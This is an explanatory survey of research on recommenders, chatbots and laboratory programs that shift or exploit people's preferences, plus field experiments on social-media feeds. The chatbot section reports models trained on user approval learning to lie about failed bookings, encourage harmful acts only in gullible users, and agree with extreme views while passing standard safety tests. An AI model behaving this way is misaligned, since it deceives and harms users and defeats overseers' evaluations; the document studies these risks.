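*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) proposes a test for whether a system is responding to a taste or creating one. The test compares the system with one that went through the same training in a world where recommendations had no effect on preferences. If the two would ever recommend different things in the same situation, the real system is exploiting "user tampering". By this test, the far-sighted feed in the worked example is tampering, because it would have chosen calm content if the appeal of outrage had stayed at 0.5. The test applies whether or not anyone intended the result, but the comparison world can be observed only in a simulation.

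In their own simulation, a recommender showed each user 30 political articles, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. The five users had different tastes. The strongly left-wing one initially clicked on 40 per cent of left-wing articles and 10 per cent of the others. The researchers assumed that seeing an article from the opposing side makes partisans more likely to click on articles from their own side, up to a maximum of 75 per cent. They took the idea from research on social media by the sociologist Christopher Bail and others. Thirty left-wing articles would get about 12 clicks from this user at the original rate and 22.5 at the maximum, so the recommender could get many more clicks by polarising people.

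They trained the recommender by Q-learning, which estimates the long-run value of each action in each situation. It learned to spend roughly the first quarter of the session finding out which side the user was on. In the second quarter it mostly showed left-wing users right-wing articles, which they rarely clicked. It then spent the second half showing them left-wing articles, which they now liked more than before. It did the reverse with right-wing users. It didn't use this strategy on the centrist, because the polarising rule didn't apply to centrists. The same pattern appeared with four users who weren't in the training.

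A much simpler recommender got about as many clicks by choosing at random for the first ten articles and then staying with whichever source had done best. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying because training kept producing the harmful strategy even though a milder one worked about as well. But about a third of the simple recommender's random articles would have come from the opposing side, so it polarised partisans too. The comparison therefore doesn't show how many clicks a recommender would get without polarising anyone.

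The polarisation here was a by-product of optimising for clicks. Sparr's master's thesis, *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems* (2022), studied recommenders that were deliberately rewarded for shifting simulated users' political beliefs, which is closer to programming people in the strong sense. Sparr presents the thesis as a warning about the future, not as proof that such manipulation is happening or is even possible with current methods.

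### Chatbots that learn from approval

Language models can simulate users who talk, while a formula is enough for users who only click. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained chatbots on the approval of simulated users who talk. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta that had already gone through safety training. The chatbot held short conversations with the simulated users, another language model judged the conversations from the user's point of view, and training made the approved kinds of reply more likely. The researchers then repeated the cycle with the newly trained chatbot.

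In the first of four settings, users told a therapy chatbot that they were tempted by something harmful, such as drugs or violence, and the chatbot learned to encourage them. In the second, users asked the chatbot to book a ticket but couldn't see that the booking tool had failed. The chatbot learned to claim that the booking had gone through, or to talk the user out of the trip. In the third, users wondered whether to try something harmful for the first time. The chatbot left out the drawbacks, and more users went ahead. In the fourth, users asked political questions, and the chatbot agreed with them, however extreme their views were. These behaviours appeared within a few rounds of training.

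In those runs every user rewarded bad behaviour, which is unrealistic for therapy. The researchers therefore made only 2 per cent of the therapy users susceptible. The background descriptions of these users suggested they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, while the others sounded independent. The chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in the 2 per cent and gave everyone else proper advice. This happened even when the chatbot was not told outright who was gullible.

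This chatbot scored no differently from the original on standard tests for flattery and toxic language. A company that checked its chatbot only with such tests, or with average user ratings, would have missed the problem.

The obvious remedies did not work reliably either. Mixing in conventional safety training data, even when it made up three-quarters of the total, improved the test scores but did little to stop the harmful behaviour. Using another model to filter out harmful conversations worked better in some settings. In the booking setting, however, the chatbot stopped lying but started steering people away from booking, which is harder to spot.

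These experiments are better evidence that chatbots can exploit preferences than that they can change them. The therapy users already wanted to do the harmful thing, and the booking users were deceived about a fact. Only the undecided users changed course, but the researchers had assumed that those who went ahead would enjoy it and rate the chatbot more highly, a set-up they call unrealistic. The training also covered only one or two turns of conversation. When the researchers tried up to ten turns, the harm did not increase significantly, perhaps because the training became unstable. A chatbot doesn't need to plan far ahead if users reward it immediately, as OpenAI's flattering GPT-4o illustrated in 2025.

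Dividing people into the susceptible and the rest may also be too simple. *When LLMs Manipulate* (2026) reports that susceptibility changed with wording and context, and that appeals to authority and emotion had the strongest effects. If so, the vulnerable 2 per cent could be different people from one day to the next.

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) studied what happens when chatbots compete for an audience. Two small models wrote sales pitches, campaign messages and social media posts. Twenty readers simulated by GPT-4o-mini compared two versions of each text, and the researchers trained the models on the winners. The trained models won more often, and in most cases they also became less honest or more inflammatory. Disinformation rose from 1.7 to 4.8 per cent of one model's posts, but fell from 7.8 to 5.5 per cent of the other's.

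The abstract pairs a 6.3 per cent gain in sales with a 14 per cent rise in deceptive marketing, but these figures come from two different training methods, so they do not describe a single trade-off. The method that produced the sales gain raised misrepresentation by only 5.7 per cent, from 2.28 to 2.41 per cent of pitches.

El and Zou checked one result against real people, who preferred the trained model's product descriptions in 56.2 per cent of 925 comparisons. People therefore shared the simulated readers' preferences to some extent, although they may not buy the product whose description they say is more tempting.

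### Estimating a shift and penalising it

Companies could try to predict how a recommender will change users' preferences before they deploy it. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) proposes doing this with records that platforms already keep of what they offered each user and what the user chose. A program trained on these records learns to infer how people's preferences change, then simulates how they would change under a new recommender.

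The researchers don't claim to know which changes in preferences are acceptable, so they name two sets of preferences that they consider fairly safe: those the user had at the start, and those the user would have developed with a recommender that picked items at random, which they call natural preference shifts. They then ask how much a user with those preferences would have valued the items that the new recommender led people to choose. The training penalises a recommender if that value is much lower than the value the user now places on the items.

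They tested this on simulated users. Following an idea from economics, these users gradually adapted their tastes to what they expected the recommender to offer. They also made users with certain tastes more predictable, so that a recommender could gain by moving others towards those tastes. The scores below are averages over 1,000 simulated histories.

| How the users' choices score | Short-sighted recommender | Far-sighted recommender | Far-sighted with penalty |
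|---|---|---|---|
| By their current preferences (engagement) | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| By their initial preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| By their "natural" preferences | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The far-sighted recommender got about 31 per cent more engagement than the short-sighted one, but its users ended up choosing things that had no value by their original standards. The short-sighted recommender also shifted users' preferences, but less. The penalty largely prevented the shift and reduced engagement by 30 per cent compared with the unpenalised version. The researchers describe this as slightly lower engagement, but a company that depends on advertising would probably not consider the drop slight.

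The penalised recommender predictably did well on the two safety measures, since its training rewarded them. A harder test is whether the method works when the program has to infer how users change. The method still ranked the recommenders correctly, but it overestimated the worst one, an unpenalised recommender trained on the inferred users. Its estimated total score across the three measures was 7.17, but the true total was 3.36.

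### Which shifts are illegitimate

A random feed is an odd baseline for how preferences would change naturally, because it still shows people whatever producers make most of, and hardly anyone has ever lived with one. Carroll et al. would ideally compare users with people who could see and weigh all the available content, but such people don't exist.

Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, object that the method would also penalise changes that people want. One of them dislikes mushrooms but would like to enjoy them. If a recommender gradually changed his taste, the method would penalise it for departing from natural drift, even though he wants the change.

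Ashton and Franklin argue that software has to take account of meta-preferences, or preferences about one's own preferences. A guilty pleasure is something a person likes but wishes they didn't, such as the Doritos in the smart pantry. People also care about how their preferences change. Someone may be glad to learn to like opera by taking a course, but object if a company causes the same change without asking. They suggest that a recommender could ask for consent before showing something likely to change a person's tastes, much as film classifications warn viewers about a film's content.

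This is a better criterion than natural drift, but it is harder to apply because the platform has to ask people what they would endorse. Ashton and Franklin think meta-preferences are more stable than ordinary preferences, but they concede that a recommender could try to change meta-preferences too and then satisfy the new ones with the user's approval.

In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) explain why a formula is unlikely to resolve the problem of changing preferences. In their example, Bob does not want to see conspiracy theories, so the first one the system shows him scores −100 by his standards at the time. But it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and each one after that scores +100. A system that maximises the total of these scores will convert Bob if it plans more than two rounds ahead, and once converted, he will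 be pleased with the result.

A system that instead goes by Bob's original preferences throughout will keep feeding him conspiracies if he believes in them at the start. A therapy chatbot built this way could go on encouraging a patient's unhealthy habits of thought long after he might have begun to question them.

The mathematics also doesn't show whether a change in preferences is harmful. If jazz replaces the conspiracy theories in the example, the same numbers describe a man who learns to love music he couldn't stand. Carroll, Foote and their co-authors compared eight definitions of what it would mean for a system to serve a person whose preferences change. They found that each definition either rewards some unwelcome influence or is so cautious that the system's best option in many situations is to do nothing.

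Some cases are still fairly clear. If a person wanted the change beforehand and still approves after learning how it came about, there is little to object to. If the person would have refused beforehand and regrets it afterwards, the company has no good defence. Bob is in between, because he would have refused but is now content. His contentment can't count for much, since the system produced it. It makes more sense to ask how the system changed his mind, especially whether it gave him reasons he could check and a chance to say no.

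### The assumptions about how people change

These simulations use different rules for how people's preferences change. In Krueger's news service, an article at the top of the page always makes the reader more interested in its topic. In Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation, an article from the opposing side makes partisans favour their own side more. A recommender trained in that simulation could therefore learn to polarise left-wing readers by showing them right-wing articles. In Krueger's simulation, the same strategy would make those readers more interested in right-wing articles.

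Small changes to a rule can also reverse the result. In the worked example, always showing outrage got 81.8 clicks in 100 rounds, while calm content got 60. If each exposure to outrage raised the chance of a click by 0.001 instead of 0.01, outrage would get about 55 clicks in 100 rounds and would need 201 rounds to catch up with calm content. If the rise stayed at 0.01 but each exposure also had a 1 per cent chance of driving the user away for good, outrage would get about 50. In both cases, even a system that plans 100 rounds ahead would show calm content and not shift the user's preferences.

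Researchers who use language models as simulated users don't have to write the rule by hand, but then nobody knows what rule the models follow. To make simulated users more realistic, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, train them to write replies that a judge, itself a language model, can't tell apart from what the real user might have said. But a simulated user could pass this test and still be far easier to persuade than the person it imitates, because the judge assesses individual replies, not how months of such conversations would change someone.

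The simulations show that if seeing something makes people click more later, ordinary training methods can find and exploit this effect even when nobody has programmed them to. Researchers can find out whether the rise per exposure is 0.01, 0.001 or zero only by measuring it in people.

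## Laboratory experiments in which algorithms steer choices

In a laboratory, researchers can choose a target behaviour in advance, let a program try to produce it in people, and count how often it succeeds. Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan did this with three simple tasks in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making* (2020). In one, their program got people to favour one of two buttons, even though both had the same number of rewards to give.

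### Practising on a model of people

A program that learns by trial and error needs more practice than volunteers can provide, so Dezfouli and colleagues trained theirs on a model of human behaviour instead. The button task alone took hundreds of thousands of training steps.

Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan began with records of 484 people who had played the task without a program working against them. They used these records to train a neural network to predict each person's next press. After every press, the network updates a summary of what the person has done and earned so far, which consists of ten numbers according to *Supplementary Information for Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*. It then turns the summary into a prediction, such as a 70 per cent chance of pressing left.

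The researchers then froze this network and used reinforcement learning to train a second network, called the adversary, against it. Before each press, the adversary decided whether each button would give a reward. It scored a point whenever the simulated person pressed the target button. A reward affects many later presses, so the adversary had to plan ahead, like the far-sighted recommenders in the simulations.

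Finally, the adversary played real people. Each person now made the choices, while the model of people only followed their presses and updated its summary. The adversary used that summary to set the next rewards. This is a closed-loop system, although the adversary had stopped learning by then and adapted to each person using tactics it had learned beforehand.

### Hiding rewards where people don't look

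The researchers recruited 157 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs. Each person chose between two squares on a screen 100 times. After each choice, a smiley or sad face showed whether they had earned a cent, but they didn't see the result for the other square. The adversary had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square. On average, people chose the target square 70 per cent of the time.

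The main trick was to "burn" the other button's rewards. Suppose the model gives someone a 90 per cent chance of pressing left, which is the target. A reward placed on the right button in that round counts towards its 25, but the person has only a 10 per cent chance of finding it. If the adversary could place all its rewards in rounds like this one, the person would on average find:

left button: 25 × 0.9 = 22.5 rewards

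right button: 25 × 0.1 = 2.5 rewards

One of two equally generous buttons would then seem nine times as generous as the other. The real adversary could not produce so large a difference, because it first had to create the preference that let it hide the rewards.

To see how the adversary did so, Dezfouli and colleagues ran it against their model. In one run, it began by rewarding the target repeatedly. Once the simulated person had settled on the target, the adversary used up rewards on the other button and rewarded the target only occasionally, which saved rewards for later without weakening the preference much. If the simulated person strayed, it briefly increased rewards on the target. In another run, the simulated person tended to return to the target after trying the other button and getting nothing. The adversary placed a reward on the other button immediately after each such attempt,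 when the simulated person had gone back to the target.

People who preferred the target drew a sensible conclusion from misleading evidence, because it did pay better in the results they saw. Steering them would be much harder if the screen also showed what the other button would have paid.

This experiment comes closer to a test of strong programming than the autoplay example did, because the researchers chose the target first and then repeatedly tried to steer the same people towards it. The adversary got people to press the target button an average of 70 times in every 100, which is 20 more than an even split. That is a large effect for such a simple set-up, but the average person still pressed the other button 30 times in every 100.

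The adversary did better against the model, reaching 76.4 per cent. Dezfouli and colleagues suggest that the people in the records may have differed from those in the test. They also point out that, more generally, an adversary can push people into situations the records don't cover, where the model's predictions are poor.

An adversary is much less effective when it is trained on the wrong model of the player. The researchers also trained one on simulated players that used Q-learning, the trial-and-error method from the previous section. It got those players to choose the target 73.4 per cent of the time, but only 58.1 per cent when tested against the model of people. The adversary trained on the model of people reached only 55.2 per cent against Q-learning. So the adversaries had not found a strategy that works on anything that learns from rewards.

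### Attention and trust

In the second task, people saw a series of 350 shapes. They had to press the space bar for a common shape, such as an orange circle, and do nothing for a rare one, such as a blue triangle. A tenth of the shapes were rare. The adversary could change only the order of the shapes and received no information about each person's performance, so this was an open-loop system. The 139 people who saw its sequence made 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 for people who saw the shapes in random order.

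That is 23 per cent more errors, but only about two extra in 350 shapes. The adversary had moved the rare shapes somewhat towards the end, when people make more mistakes. It could not put them all there, because people would probably have noticed and become more alert. The comparison is a little weaker because the researchers collected the random-order results first and the adversary's results afterwards, rather than assigning people to the two conditions at random.

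The third task was a trust game in which the adversary played the trustee. In each of ten rounds, a person received 20 units, each worth a cent, and could send any number of them to the trustee. The experimenters tripled whatever the person sent, and the trustee then chose how much to return.

Dezfouli and colleagues trained one version of the trustee to earn as much as it could. Playing against 209 people, it repaid generously at first, then cut its repayments sharply and returned nothing in the last round. When someone sent very little in an early round, it sometimes gave back as much as 75 per cent, which tended to bring in larger sums later. It earned significantly more than a trustee that repaid at random.

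The researchers trained another version to make both sides' total earnings as equal as possible. If a person sends 10 units, the trustee receives 30 and can return 10, which leaves each side with 20. If the person sends fewer than 5, no repayment can close the gap, so this version also repaid generously at first to encourage larger investments. In a test with 155 people, it produced a smaller earnings gap than either the random trustee or the profit-maximising one.

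The two versions used the same method and the same model of people, and differed only in their objective. The fair version still steered people, because it built up their trust to change how much they sent. But it steered them towards a result that many of them would probably have accepted if asked.

### Models against intuition

The button task came from a contest. In *From choice architecture to choice engineering*, Dan and Loewenstein (2019) invited researchers to design reward schedules that would make people prefer one button. Each schedule had to place 25 rewards on each button over 100 rounds. Dan and Loewenstein wanted to know whether mathematical models of how people choose would steer people better than psychological principles, such as the power of first impressions. The first approach is "choice engineering", and the second is what Thaler calls "choice architecture".

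The rules allow about 6 × 10⁴⁶ ways to place the rewards, too many to test on people, but an engineer with a good model can search them by computer. Dan and Loewenstein illustrated this with a simulated player that used Q-learning. Their intuitive schedule put the target button's rewards at the beginning and the other button's at the end.

| Schedule | Share of presses on the target |
|---|---|
| Fixed, based on intuition | 55% |
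| Fixed, calculated from the right model | 64% |
| Fixed, calculated from a wrong model | 53% |
| Adaptive, calculated from the right model | 70% |
| Adaptive, calculated from a wrong model | 52% |

Using the right model worked much better than intuition, but using a wrong one worked slightly worse. Nobody knew which model was right for people, so the contest was a fair test of the idea. The organisers planned to judge two tracks separately, a static one for schedules fixed in advance and a dynamic one for programs that responded to each press. A total of 3,521 people took part, each facing a single schedule.

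Dan, Plonsky and Loewenstein (2025) concluded in *Behavior engineering using quantitative reinforcement learning models* that choice engineering was the most successful approach. According to Hebrew University's *Beyond intuition* (2025), the best schedule relied on a model called CATIE, which combines people's average past results with trends, habit and a tendency to explore. This schedule beat those based on Q-learning and on intuition. Plonsky had designed CATIE with a colleague.

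Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem reported in *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns* (2025) that a hand-written rule based on intuition about psychology beat every other entry. People facing the rule chose the target 69.8 per cent of the time.

The two papers are compatible because they are about different tracks. CATIE won the static track, and the hand-written rule won the dynamic one. The rule also beat the best fixed schedule by about five percentage points, but it had the advantage of being able to react to the player's choices. Dan and Loewenstein had pointed out in advance that an adaptive schedule can always do at least as well as a fixed one if its designer understands the player, since it can ignore the player's responses.

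CATIE's lead in its own track was also narrow. The designers of the hand-written rule had entered a fixed schedule too, again based on intuition. *Behind RaCaS*, an account by one of them, says that this schedule reached about 64 per cent, which was not significantly different from CATIE's result. The university's claim that CATIE significantly outperformed intuition can still be true of the intuitive schedules as a group.

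Outside the contest, Dezfouli and colleagues' adversary had reached 70 per cent in much the same task without any hand-written psychology. On this evidence, adaptive programs built by machine learning steer people about as well as those written by hand from psychological ideas. The hand-written rule required some good ideas and a few rounds of testing on colleagues, while the machine-learning program required records of 484 people. For a company that already has the records, machine learning is easier to repeat for a new target.

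### The appeal of a pattern

Shani-Narkiss and Amsalem got the idea for their rule, RaCaS ("Regularity as Carrot and Stick"), while trying out schedules on lab members, who kept saying they had worked out the logic.

In the first 11 rounds, the rule rewarded every second press of the target button. It then rewarded every third press, every fourth and, around the middle of the session, every fifth, before shortening the interval again. If someone tried the other button, the pattern paused until they returned to the target. Like the adversary, the rule placed the other button's rewards mostly in rounds when the person was unlikely to press it, and put the rest at the end of the session.

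On average, the 262 people who faced RaCaS ended up 1.16 standard deviations from an even split, toward the target. An effect above 0.8 usually counts as large. The standard deviation, which measures how much people varied, works out to about 17 percentage points. If the results followed a bell curve, roughly one person in eight would have chosen the target less than half the time. The effect is measured against an even split rather than an untreated group, so it isn't directly comparable to the much smaller effects that reviews report for nudges.

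Shani-Narkiss and colleagues take the result as evidence that regularity attracts people in its own right. That may well be true, but the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of regularity, because RaCaS also hid the other button's rewards. As people tried that button less often, RaCaS could hide more of its rewards, and those who did try it usually found nothing. The adversary relied on the same hiding and got almost the same result without a rule about regular patterns. A better test would hide the rewards equally well in two groups and give only one of them a pattern. The researchers acknowledge that they can't separate a liking for predictability from a sense of control or a dislike of risk.

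The bias cost people money, though not much. Those who faced RaCaS earned about 25 cents on average, the same as they could expect from pressing at random. Pressing one button 100 times would have earned them exactly 25 cents. People who divided their presses fairly evenly, with 40 to 60 per cent on the target, earned 28 cents, while the others earned 24.6. The difference is probably partly due to the final rounds, when the remaining rewards had to be assigned and only people who were still exploring found them.

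### A hundred choices for a cent each

With about three cents at stake, people had little reason to work out what was going on. A larger sum might have made them explore more or stick with a button that seemed to work. None of these experiments varied the stakes, so they don't show what effect a larger sum would have.

The experiments also lasted for a single session. In the simulations, the worrying results depended on a system that changes people over hundreds of exposures and later benefits from the change. A hundred presses is enough to see people learn which button seems to pay, but not to see whether their tastes change. Nothing in the button task suggests that preferences shifted, since people wanted cents throughout. The program changed what they believed about the buttons, much as a chatbot that lies about a failed booking changes what its user believes about the booking.

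The most artificial feature is the experimenters' control over feedback. They decided what every press would earn, and participants had no third button, no friend to ask and no way to see what they had missed. A video platform can control which clip comes next, but it can't make a dull clip enjoyable. Social approval is a closer match, because a network that controls who sees a post has some influence over how many likes it gets, as in the example of the angler and the dam.

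Shani-Narkiss and colleagues describe 69.8 per cent as a lower bound on what their rule could achieve, since many of its details were arbitrary and open to improvement. That is plausible for the same task, but the figure isn't a lower bound outside the laboratory, where they concede the effect may shrink.

The experiments show that people can notice everything on the screen and still miss its purpose. RaCaS even depended on people spotting the pattern, and some may have felt clever for doing so, but they did not know the pattern was there to keep them away from the other button.

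### Detecting a rigged schedule

*Attractor Inversion*, a paper by George, Iyer and colleagues for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, proposes a way to recognise such schedules from records of people's behaviour. An auditor would want to do this if they suspected a company of using the schedules.

The researchers fitted a very small neural network to people's choices in a two-button task and a task like the one with the shapes. They then calculated where the network's preference for a button would settle if pressing it kept giving no reward. With ordinary rewards, the preference settled at −0.24 on a log-odds scale, which corresponds to a 44 per cent chance of pressing the button. When an adversary controlled the rewards, it settled at 1.11, or about 75 per cent. People trained by the adversary behaved as if a long run of failures was no reason to stop, which is consistent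 with the adversary rewarding them only now and then.

George and colleagues suggest that an auditor could calculate this figure for each user and flag anyone whose figure falls outside the natural range. They also found that people's earlier behaviour partly predicted how far an adversary would move them, with a correlation of −0.60, which leaves nearly two-thirds of the variation unexplained. About 36 per cent of people resisted, and they had been almost indifferent between the options at the start.

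They call the method deployable, but it has a problem outside the laboratory. The auditor has to know the natural range, and on a large platform some ranking system has already shaped everyone's behaviour. People's behaviour also changes without any steering, as when someone takes up running and starts to click on shoes. Predicting who is susceptible could help a manipulator at least as much as an auditor, because it identifies the people most worth targeting.

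### When people learn an AI system's bias

A program can also shift people's judgements even when it isn't designed to push them in a particular direction. Glickman and Sharot (2024) studied this in experiments with 1,401 participants, reported in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*.

Researchers first showed 50 people groups of 12 faces for half a second and asked whether the faces were, on average, more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the groups were more sad, but people answered "sad" 53 per cent of the time. The researchers then trained a neural network on these 5,000 answers. It classified 65 per cent of new groups of faces as more sad.

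The network exaggerated the bias because people's answers were inconsistent. Suppose it couldn't tell the groups apart at all and knew only that 53 per cent of the answers were "sad". If it also said "sad" 53 per cent of the time, it would match people's answers in about half of cases:

0.53 × 0.53 + 0.47 × 0.47 ≈ 0.50

Because 53 per cent of the answers used to train the network were "sad", it could match that share by always saying "sad". Glickman and Sharot confirmed this by training the network on random answers with the same bias, after which it said "sad" every time. When they trained it on accurate answers with a 3 per cent bias, its own bias stayed at 3 per cent.

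A new group of 50 people then judged 300 sets of faces. After giving each answer, they saw the network's answer and could change their own. They changed it in about a third of the rounds in which the two answers differed. More importantly, the first answers they gave, before seeing the network's, also changed. They had answered "sad" 49.9 per cent of the time before working with the network. That share averaged 56.3 per cent while they worked with it and reached 61.4 per cent in the last 50 rounds.

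The researchers repeated the experiment with other people's answers in place of the network's, and with false labels. The table gives the average rise in "sad" answers, in percentage points.

| Whose answers people saw | Told it was an AI system | Told it was a person |
|---|---|---|
| The network's | 6.4 | 3.9 |
| Other people's | 2.5 | 0.9 |

The 0.9 is too small to distinguish from chance. So part of the effect came from the network's more consistent bias, and part from people being more willing to learn from what they believed was an AI system. That willingness may have been reasonable, since people had been told only that the system had learned to do the task, and many would expect it to outperform them.

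Glickman and Sharot call this a feedback loop, but they ran only one cycle. They trained the network on people's answers, and the network then influenced other people. They did not retrain it on the new answers, so the experiment did not test whether the bias would keep growing, level off or fade as people noticed that something was wrong.

In another experiment, 120 people estimated what share of a cloud of moving dots was drifting to the right, and worked in turn with three simple algorithms. One was always correct, one was erratic, and one overestimated the share by 25 percentage points on average. With the biased algorithm, people's own estimates rose by about 2 points. When another 50 people worked with it for five times as long, their estimates were about 5 points too high, a fifth of the algorithm's error. People gave their estimates before they saw the algorithm's, so they weren't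 copying it.

The accurate algorithm reduced people's average error from 15 points to 13.5, and reduced it further for those who worked only with that algorithm. Learning from a machine is dangerous only when the machine is wrong, but people in this task had no independent way to check whether it was.

Afterwards, the participants rated the accurate algorithm's influence on them about a point higher on a seven-point scale than the biased one's, although by the researchers' measures the two had influenced them equally. This is unrecognised influence, in which people know that the algorithm is there and see all its answers, but misjudge how it has affected their own. There is good evidence that people underestimated the influence, but not that they were completely unaware of it. Some participants may also have taken "influence" to mean how much they had chosen to rely on an algorithm, in which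 case a lower rating for one they distrusted would be an honest answer.

The last experiment used a real product, the image generator Stable Diffusion. When asked for photographs of a financial manager, it produced white men 85 per cent of the time, well above their actual share of financial managers. Fifty people looked at these pictures in 100 rounds, seeing three at a time for a second and a half. Before and after, they saw six faces of different races and sexes and picked the person they thought most likely to be a financial manager. They picked white men 32.4 per cent of the time before seeing the pictures and 38.2 per cent after. Among 50 people who looked at abstract patterns instead, the figure fell from 28.4 to 27.3 per cent.

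The change was about seven points larger in the first group, and a follow-up experiment gave similar results. But the researchers had told people the pictures showed financial managers and then asked them who looked like one, so some may have given the answer the pictures seemed to suggest. The second test also came straight after the pictures, and Glickman and Sharot did not test anyone again later, so they don't know whether the change lasted even until the next day.

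## Field experiments on feeds, advertising and health apps

Field experiments measure how much people's behaviour can be steered outside the laboratory. Researchers randomly assign real users to different versions of a feed, advertisement or app, then compare how the groups behave.

### A voting reminder and a week of gloomier posts

On the day of the 2010 US congressional elections, Facebook showed about 60 million adult users a reminder to vote, with an "I Voted" button and pictures of friends who had clicked it. Another 600,000 or so saw the reminder without the pictures, and a similar number saw no reminder. Robert Bond and his co-authors checked about six million of the users against public voting records and reported the results in *Nature* in 2012. People who saw their friends' faces were about 0.4 of a percentage point more likely to vote than people who saw no reminder. The reminder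 without faces made no detectable difference. The researchers estimated that the message produced 340,000 extra votes, including votes by friends of the people who saw it.

Facebook repeated the experiment in the 2012 presidential election. *Social influence and political mobilization* (Jones, Bond and colleagues, 2017) again found a significant rise in voting, even though such reminders usually have less effect in big elections, when people get them from many sources.

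No algorithm learned from users' responses to the reminder, so this was open-loop steering. The reminder's purpose was clear to anyone who read it, but users didn't know they were in an experiment.

In January 2012, Facebook ran a week-long experiment on 689,003 users without their knowledge. It hid some cheerful posts from one group and some gloomy posts from another. Adam Kramer of Facebook and two academics published the results in 2014 as evidence of "emotional contagion", the spread of moods from person to person. People who saw fewer cheerful posts used fewer positive words in their own posts, by about one word in every thousand, and slightly more negative ones. That doesn't prove they felt worse, because people also adjust their tone to match those around them.

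The study caused an outcry. Its authors argued that users had agreed to such research by accepting Facebook's data policy. Critics replied that people consent to research only if they know about the study and can refuse. Cornell University had decided that its ethics board did not need to review the work because Facebook had collected the data. The journal later published an expression of concern. The effect was small, but that is a weak defence because Facebook ran the experiment to find out how large the effect would be.

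### Changing feeds during the 2020 election

In 2020 Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, worked with academics on experiments around the US presidential election. This time the participants consented. The academics had the final say over the analysis, and Meta could not block publication.

*How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment that replaced the usual algorithmic feed with a chronological one, which shows the newest posts first. People spent substantially less time on both Facebook and Instagram, and saw more political posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources. After three months, their political knowledge, views on issues and feelings about the other party had not changed significantly. The researchers had expected polarisation to fall, according to Tech Policy Press' *A primer on the Meta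 2020 US election research studies*. Another experiment removed reshared posts from Facebook for three months. People clicked less and knew a little less about the news, but were no less polarised.

Nyhan, Settle and colleagues tested the echo chamber idea on 23,377 Facebook users in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (2023). For three months they moved posts from friends, pages and groups on the user's own political side further down the feed. These posts made up 36 per cent of what people saw, compared with 54 per cent in the control group. The change had no detectable effect on any of eight measures of political attitudes, and the researchers could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more. People partly offset the change by reacting more often to the like-minded posts they still saw.

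The project's most recent paper is *Untrustworthy Sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020* (Bergeron-Boutin, Nyhan and colleagues, 2026). The researchers cut posts from sources that repeatedly publish misinformation by about 70 per cent for several months and found no measurable effect, even among people who had been seeing a lot of them. In a University of Technology Sydney commentary, *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026), a misinformation researcher warned that technology companies may use this result to exonerate themselves. The result would be poor evidence for that, because removing misinformation late in a campaign cannot undo what people had already come to believe.

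### Why time moves and opinions mostly don't

Engineers have trained the usual feed algorithm to keep people from getting bored and closing the app. When researchers switch it off, time on the service falls within minutes. Nobody trained these feeds to change views on immigration, and there is no reason to expect switching off the algorithm to return those views to what they were before.

Politics is also a small part of most people's feeds, making up 6.9 per cent of the feed for the median Facebook user in the study by Nyhan and colleagues. An experiment can therefore rearrange the whole feed and still change only a few political posts a day, and people also get political news from television and their families.

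Opinions about parties move slowly, too. Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, in *The effects of political advertising on Facebook and Instagram*, cite an estimate that affective polarisation in the United States has grown by 0.021 standard deviations a year since 1978. Affective polarisation is the gap between how people feel about their own party and how they feel about the other one. Suppose that feeds had caused all of that growth. Three months of it would come to:

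0.021 × 3/12 ≈ 0.005 standard deviations

The most precise of the 2020 experiments could detect effects of about 0.03, six times the effect of a feed that raised polarisation at the rate it has actually risen. The experiments therefore could not have detected such a feed. Their results don't support the critics of feeds either, and much of the rise in polarisation came before social media existed.

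Meta also made 63 emergency changes to Facebook's ordinary feed during the election period, so the researchers were comparing the chronological feed with an unusual algorithm that Meta kept changing.

Such experiments also cannot detect how ranking changes what people post. Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, argues that people who post learn from ranking what will spread, which gradually changes what is available for everyone to read. Giving one reader a chronological feed doesn't change what others write, so that reader still sees posts written to rank well. Clementson's article is a commentary and doesn't measure this effect, but the limitation it describes is real.

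### Two experiments on X that found a change

Academics working without the platform's help have had more striking results on X, formerly Twitter. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) asked volunteers to install a browser extension that reordered their feeds as they loaded. A language model checked each political post for eight features, such as hostility to the other party and support for undemocratic practices, and posts with at least four counted as hostile. The extension pushed hostile posts down for some people and added more of them for others. The study lasted ten days, with feeds altered for the last seven, and 1,256 people completed it.

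Before and after the experiment, people rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Those who saw fewer hostile posts ended up 2.1 points warmer than their control group, and those who saw more ended up 2.5 points colder than theirs. Both effects were only just statistically distinguishable from zero. People also reported more anger and sadness while scrolling through the more hostile feed, but that difference had disappeared in the survey after the experiment.

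Piccardi and colleagues compare each shift to about three years of change in American attitudes. The comparison makes the effect sound more durable than it can be. If every week of a calmer feed added 2.1 degrees, a year would add about 110, which is more than the whole scale. The effect must level off or fade, and a survey the day after the study can't show which happens.

Removing the hostile posts did not significantly change how much people used X, or how often they liked and reshared posts. So X could apparently make its feed less hostile without losing much activity, though a larger study might detect a small drop.

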